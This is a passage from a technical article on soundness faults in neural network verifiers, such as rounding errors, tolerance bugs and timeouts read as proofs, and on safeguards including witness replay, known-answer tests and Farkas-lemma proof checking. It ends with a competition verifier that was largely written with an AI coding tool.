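Verifiers round numbers when they compute bounds. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation can change a result by about 6 parts in 100 million. A neuron connected to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image adds that many products, so the errors can add up to almost 0.02% of the products' total size. If the absolute values of the products sum to 100, the computed bound could be wrong by 0.018. The errors usually mostly cancel, but a proof has to hold in the worst case. With 64-bit numbers, the error in this example would be less than 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

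A tool can keep its proofs sound by computing how large the rounding error could be and adding it to every upper bound. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness when the tool runs on an ordinary processor. The developers of alabsystems' *ny*, a verifier written in Rust, also claim certified limits on rounding error in every calculation that affects a verdict. They describe *ny* as still under active development. It was not among the 2026 entrants, and its competition record can't yet support the claim.

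Some errors come from tolerances that developers add deliberately. A verifier might accept a property as proved if the upper bound is no more than 0.000001 above the threshold, to avoid rejecting true properties because of rounding. On SAT ReLU, this would produce a false proof for any satisfiable formula with an upper bound of exactly 1. *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports several such tolerance problems in widely used verifiers, along with one implementation bug.

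Exact bounds on a mathematical function can still be wrong for the network as it runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which computes x/(1 + |x|). The mathematical function never decreases as x grows, but its 32-bit version sometimes does.

For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. For x = 0.0949, the sum 1.0949 rounds down to 1.09, and the output is 0.0871. For x = 0.0951, the sum rounds up to 1.10, and the output drops to 0.0865. A verifier that assumes the function never decreases would take 0.0865 as the largest output for all x up to 0.0951, but x = 0.0949 gives 0.0871.

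Verifying the program code itself would avoid this gap. The same paper notes that software verifiers do not scale well to large networks, so users adopt idealised infinite-precision models or give up on proofs and rely on testing. For most competition benchmarks, adding a small safety margin to every bound is probably more practical.

Rounding errors are hard to recognise in the results. They should appear as isolated false proofs on instances where the true maximum is very close to the threshold, and a different machine may not reproduce them. A tool that gives dozens of false proofs on one benchmark usually has a problem other than rounding, unless the benchmark puts every counterexample at the threshold, as SAT ReLU does.

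### A result handler that defaults to unknown

Several of these faults arise because the program is structured to report unsat when it has found no evidence against the property. A safer handler reports unsat only when it has evidence that the property holds in every case. The following pseudocode assumes that a counterexample needs an output of at least `threshold`.

```
function solve(case):
    case.status = OPEN
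    try:
        r = solver.run(case)
    on any error or timeout:
        return
    if r.status is INFEASIBLE:
        case.status = PROVED
    else if r.status is OPTIMAL and r.maximum + margin < threshold:
        case.status = PROVED

function proved(case):
    if case.status is PROVED:
        return true
    if case was split:
        return proved(case.left) and proved(case.right)
    return false

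function verdict(network_file, spec_file, roots, candidate):
    if candidate exists:
        write candidate to witness_file
        if replay(network_file, spec_file, witness_file) is CORRECT:
            return "sat"
        delete witness_file
    wanted = number of alternatives in spec_file
    if wanted > 0 and length(roots) equals wanted
       and proved(root) for every root in roots:
        return "unsat"
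    return "unknown"
```

Each root is one way the property could fail, such as a particular wrong label scoring highest. The handler counts the roots because, in many programming languages, checking that every item in a list meets a condition succeeds when the list is empty. Without the count, a program would report unsat for any network if the parser found no output conditions.

The function `proved` follows the splits instead of checking whether the list of open cases is empty. A case that was lost after a memory error still has the status OPEN, so the verdict is unknown. The handler relies on the two halves of each split covering the whole case, which needs a separate test.

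For the claim y < 1.5 on the toy network, the solver finds a maximum of 1 on each half of the input range. With a small margin, this proves both halves, and the verifier returns unsat. If the solver times out on one half, the verifier returns unknown, even though the claim is true. Some solvers also report a valid upper bound when they time out, and a less conservative handler could accept that bound as a proof if it is below the threshold by more than the margin.

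If a candidate fails its replay but every case is proved, the evidence is contradictory. The cause may be a borderline instance or a bug in the bounds. The pseudocode returns unsat in this situation, but a team that cares more about avoiding false proofs than about points could return unknown and record the instance for later inspection.

The script around the tool should also default to "unknown". Before the verifier starts, it should delete any old result file and write "unknown", then replace that answer only if the handler returns another one. If a crash occurs, the team then misses only the points for that instance.

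The handler accepts "infeasible" as a proof, so it would not have helped Marabou in 2023. ny uses no outside solver in any calculation that decides a verdict. This removes errors in how a tool communicates with an outside solver, but it makes ny depend on its own solver, which has had far fewer users to find its bugs.

### What each test can catch

Each safeguard covers only some of the faults.

| Fault | Replaying the witness | Sampled runs against bounds | Known-answer tests | Separately checked proof |
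|---|---|---|---|---|
| timeout read as a proof | no | no | yes | yes |
| script invents a verdict | only for sat | no | yes, if they use the script | only for unsat |
| damaged witness | yes | no | yes | no |
| misread specification | only for sat, with a separate parser | no | yes | yes, with a separate parser |
| wrong operator bound | no | often | yes, if they include the operator | yes |
| rounding in a bound | no | rarely | sometimes | yes, with exact arithmetic |

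Replaying witnesses in ONNX Runtime takes the least effort of these safeguards, and with it Agate would have answered "unknown" instead of submitting the witnesses that were rejected. The replay program has to read the witness from the saved file, because checking the numbers in memory would miss errors made in writing them. It should also check the original specification with a different parser from the verifier's, because the same parser would misread a condition the same way both times.

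ACT's built-in safeguard tests the bounds directly with sampled runs. Its developers cite a 2026 paper on the method, *Detecting unsoundness in neural network verifiers via concrete-abstract consistency*, by Sui, a member of the ACT team, and Liu. In the tanh example, the function lies above the faulty line on about 86% of the range, so a single random input would probably expose the error.

Random inputs are much less effective at exposing wrong bounds for neurons with many inputs. A neuron that adds 100 values, each between −1 and 1, has a maximum of 100, but the sum of 100 random values is usually within about 12 of zero. If a bug produced an upper bound of 25 instead of 100, a thousand random inputs would miss the error more than 99% of the time. Setting every value to 1 would expose it immediately. A better check would search for inputs that make each neuron as large as possible, as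 an attack searches for counterexamples.

Known-answer tests, such as SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, check the final verdict, so they can expose faults in any part of the program. Troxell and colleagues construct more networks whose correct robustness verdict they can calculate in advance. They also define Difficulty Profiles, measurable properties that describe what makes an instance hard. These profiles could help with a weakness of small test networks, which may never trigger the code a verifier uses on difficult problems.

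Developers can also write simpler tests. For a tiny network with one operator, they can calculate the maximum output by hand and test thresholds just above and below it. The toy network has a maximum of 1, so a verifier may report unsat for the property y < 1.01 but never for y < 0.99.

The same idea works for a large network with an unknown maximum. A tool that has proved y < 5 must not report a counterexample to y < 6, because any input that gives an output of at least 6 also violates y < 5. The developer doesn't need to know the correct verdict to use this test, and can run it on any benchmark by changing one number in the specification.

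When a verifier fails a test on a network with thousands of neurons, the faulty code can be hard to find. DelBugV, a tool that Elsaleh and Katz published in 2023, shrinks a network that triggers a bug while preserving the error. Zhou and colleagues describe it as isolating the smallest structure responsible, and note that it needs an instance already known to trigger the bug.

These tests don't cover changes the team makes to the program afterwards. Shriver writes that he has since improved Agate's test suite to detect similar bugs. The organisers' open-source evaluation platform would help with last-minute changes. A team can run it on its own server, where the platform installs the tool in a Docker container (an isolated software environment) and runs the same sequence of steps as the competition. This should reveal missing packages, scripts that fail on a fresh machine and result files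 in the wrong format.

The organisers published the platform mainly because running every trial submission on Amazon's machines had become expensive. A local run may give different results because a different processor may round differently, and it can't identify a false proof unless the correct answers are known. Teams should include a few false properties in the trial run, with the attack switched off, to test the scripts and the proof code together.

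### Proofs that another program can check

The tests above can only show that a verifier makes mistakes on some inputs. A checked proof supports a particular unsat verdict even if the verifier contains errors, and for linear constraints the proof can be short.

Take the claim y < 1.5 on the toy network and the half of the range where x lies between 0 and 1. There the network's output is simply x, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

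x ≤ 1
y − x ≤ 0
−y ≤ −1.5

Adding the three lines cancels x and y and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The verifier only needs to output the multiplier for each line, here 1, 1 and 1. A checker can then confirm the contradiction by multiplying and adding, without any search. The other half of the range works the same way with −x in place of x.

By the Farkas lemma, any set of linear inequalities without a solution has such multipliers. If a solution exists, no multipliers can produce a contradiction. For the false claim y < 0.8, the last line becomes −y ≤ −0.8, and the sum is 0 ≤ 0.2, which is true. A solver that wrongly returned "infeasible" could not supply valid multipliers, so the checker would reject the proof.

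Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz introduced a method for neural network verifiers to produce proofs in 2022. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later developed a separate checker for Marabou's proofs, based on the Farkas lemma. They argue that it gives stronger independent guarantees and could let interactive theorem provers, which people use to build machine-checked mathematical proofs, use results from neural network verifiers. NeuralSAT's developers Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen also wrote *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* with Matthew Dwyer.

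Such proofs can become large because each case needs its own multipliers. As a rough estimate, an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons and three constraints per neuron needs about 900 multipliers per case. A proof with 10,000 cases would contain nine million numbers, or about 72 megabytes. The checker does far less work than the verifier, but it must also confirm that the cases cover the whole input range.

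A checker can account for rounding errors in the solver's multipliers. Because the multipliers are only approximate, the sum may contain a tiny leftover such as 0.000000001·x instead of cancelling exactly. The checker can use exact fractions and the limits on x to calculate the largest effect of this leftover, which in the example above is far smaller than the gap of 0.5.

A competition would need a common format before it could require proofs, because existing proof methods are tied to particular verifiers. The Farkas lemma covers only linear constraints, so a checker would also need rules for the multiplications in vision transformers. A format limited to ReLU networks would not have covered Marabou's false proofs, which arose on vision transformers.

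Ladner and colleagues support their longer-term goal of requiring proofs by citing the papers by Isac and by Duong, as well as one on abstraction-based proofs that two of the organisers co-wrote. The organisers could start with voluntary proofs on ReLU benchmarks and mark each unsat verdict that a checker has confirmed. Teams would keep their points for unconfirmed verdicts, and users could see which verdicts had been checked. The checker should read the original network and specification itself, because if the verifier misreads the specification, its proof can be valid and its verdict still wrong.

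### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second in 2026 without a penalty, although an AI model wrote most of it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by describing what you want and letting a model write the code. Bak discusses the process in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

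The tool combines several kinds of bounds with an optimisation solver and a branch-and-bound method that runs on a graphics card, which its developers describe as "maybe new". The faults described above could therefore occur in many parts of it. The same two people also worked on the 2026 version of nnenum, which had 58 penalties.

Besides the absence of penalties, a comparison with α,β-CROWN supports Vibecheck's proofs. Of Vibecheck's 1,947 accepted proofs, 1,286 were on 13 benchmarks where α,β-CROWN solved every instance. Vibecheck would have been penalised if α,β-CROWN had submitted an exact counterexample to any of them, so the two tools almost certainly agreed on all 1,286. Vibecheck also never had more proofs than α,β-CROWN on a regular benchmark, unlike ACT on the vision transformers.

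This agreement would be weaker evidence if the two tools shared mistakes. Vibecheck's method of tightening bounds is modelled on one from α,β-CROWN, whose source code is public. A language model may have seen that code in training and could reproduce a bug along with the method. Vibecheck's clean record on SoundnessBench doesn't rule this out for the rarer layers, because the benchmark's 2026 version leaves them out.

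The other 661 proofs include 111 on the vision transformers, where no competing verifier could have refuted a false proof. Running Vibecheck with its attack switched off on the original SoundnessBench collection would test the parts of its code that the competition barely exercised.
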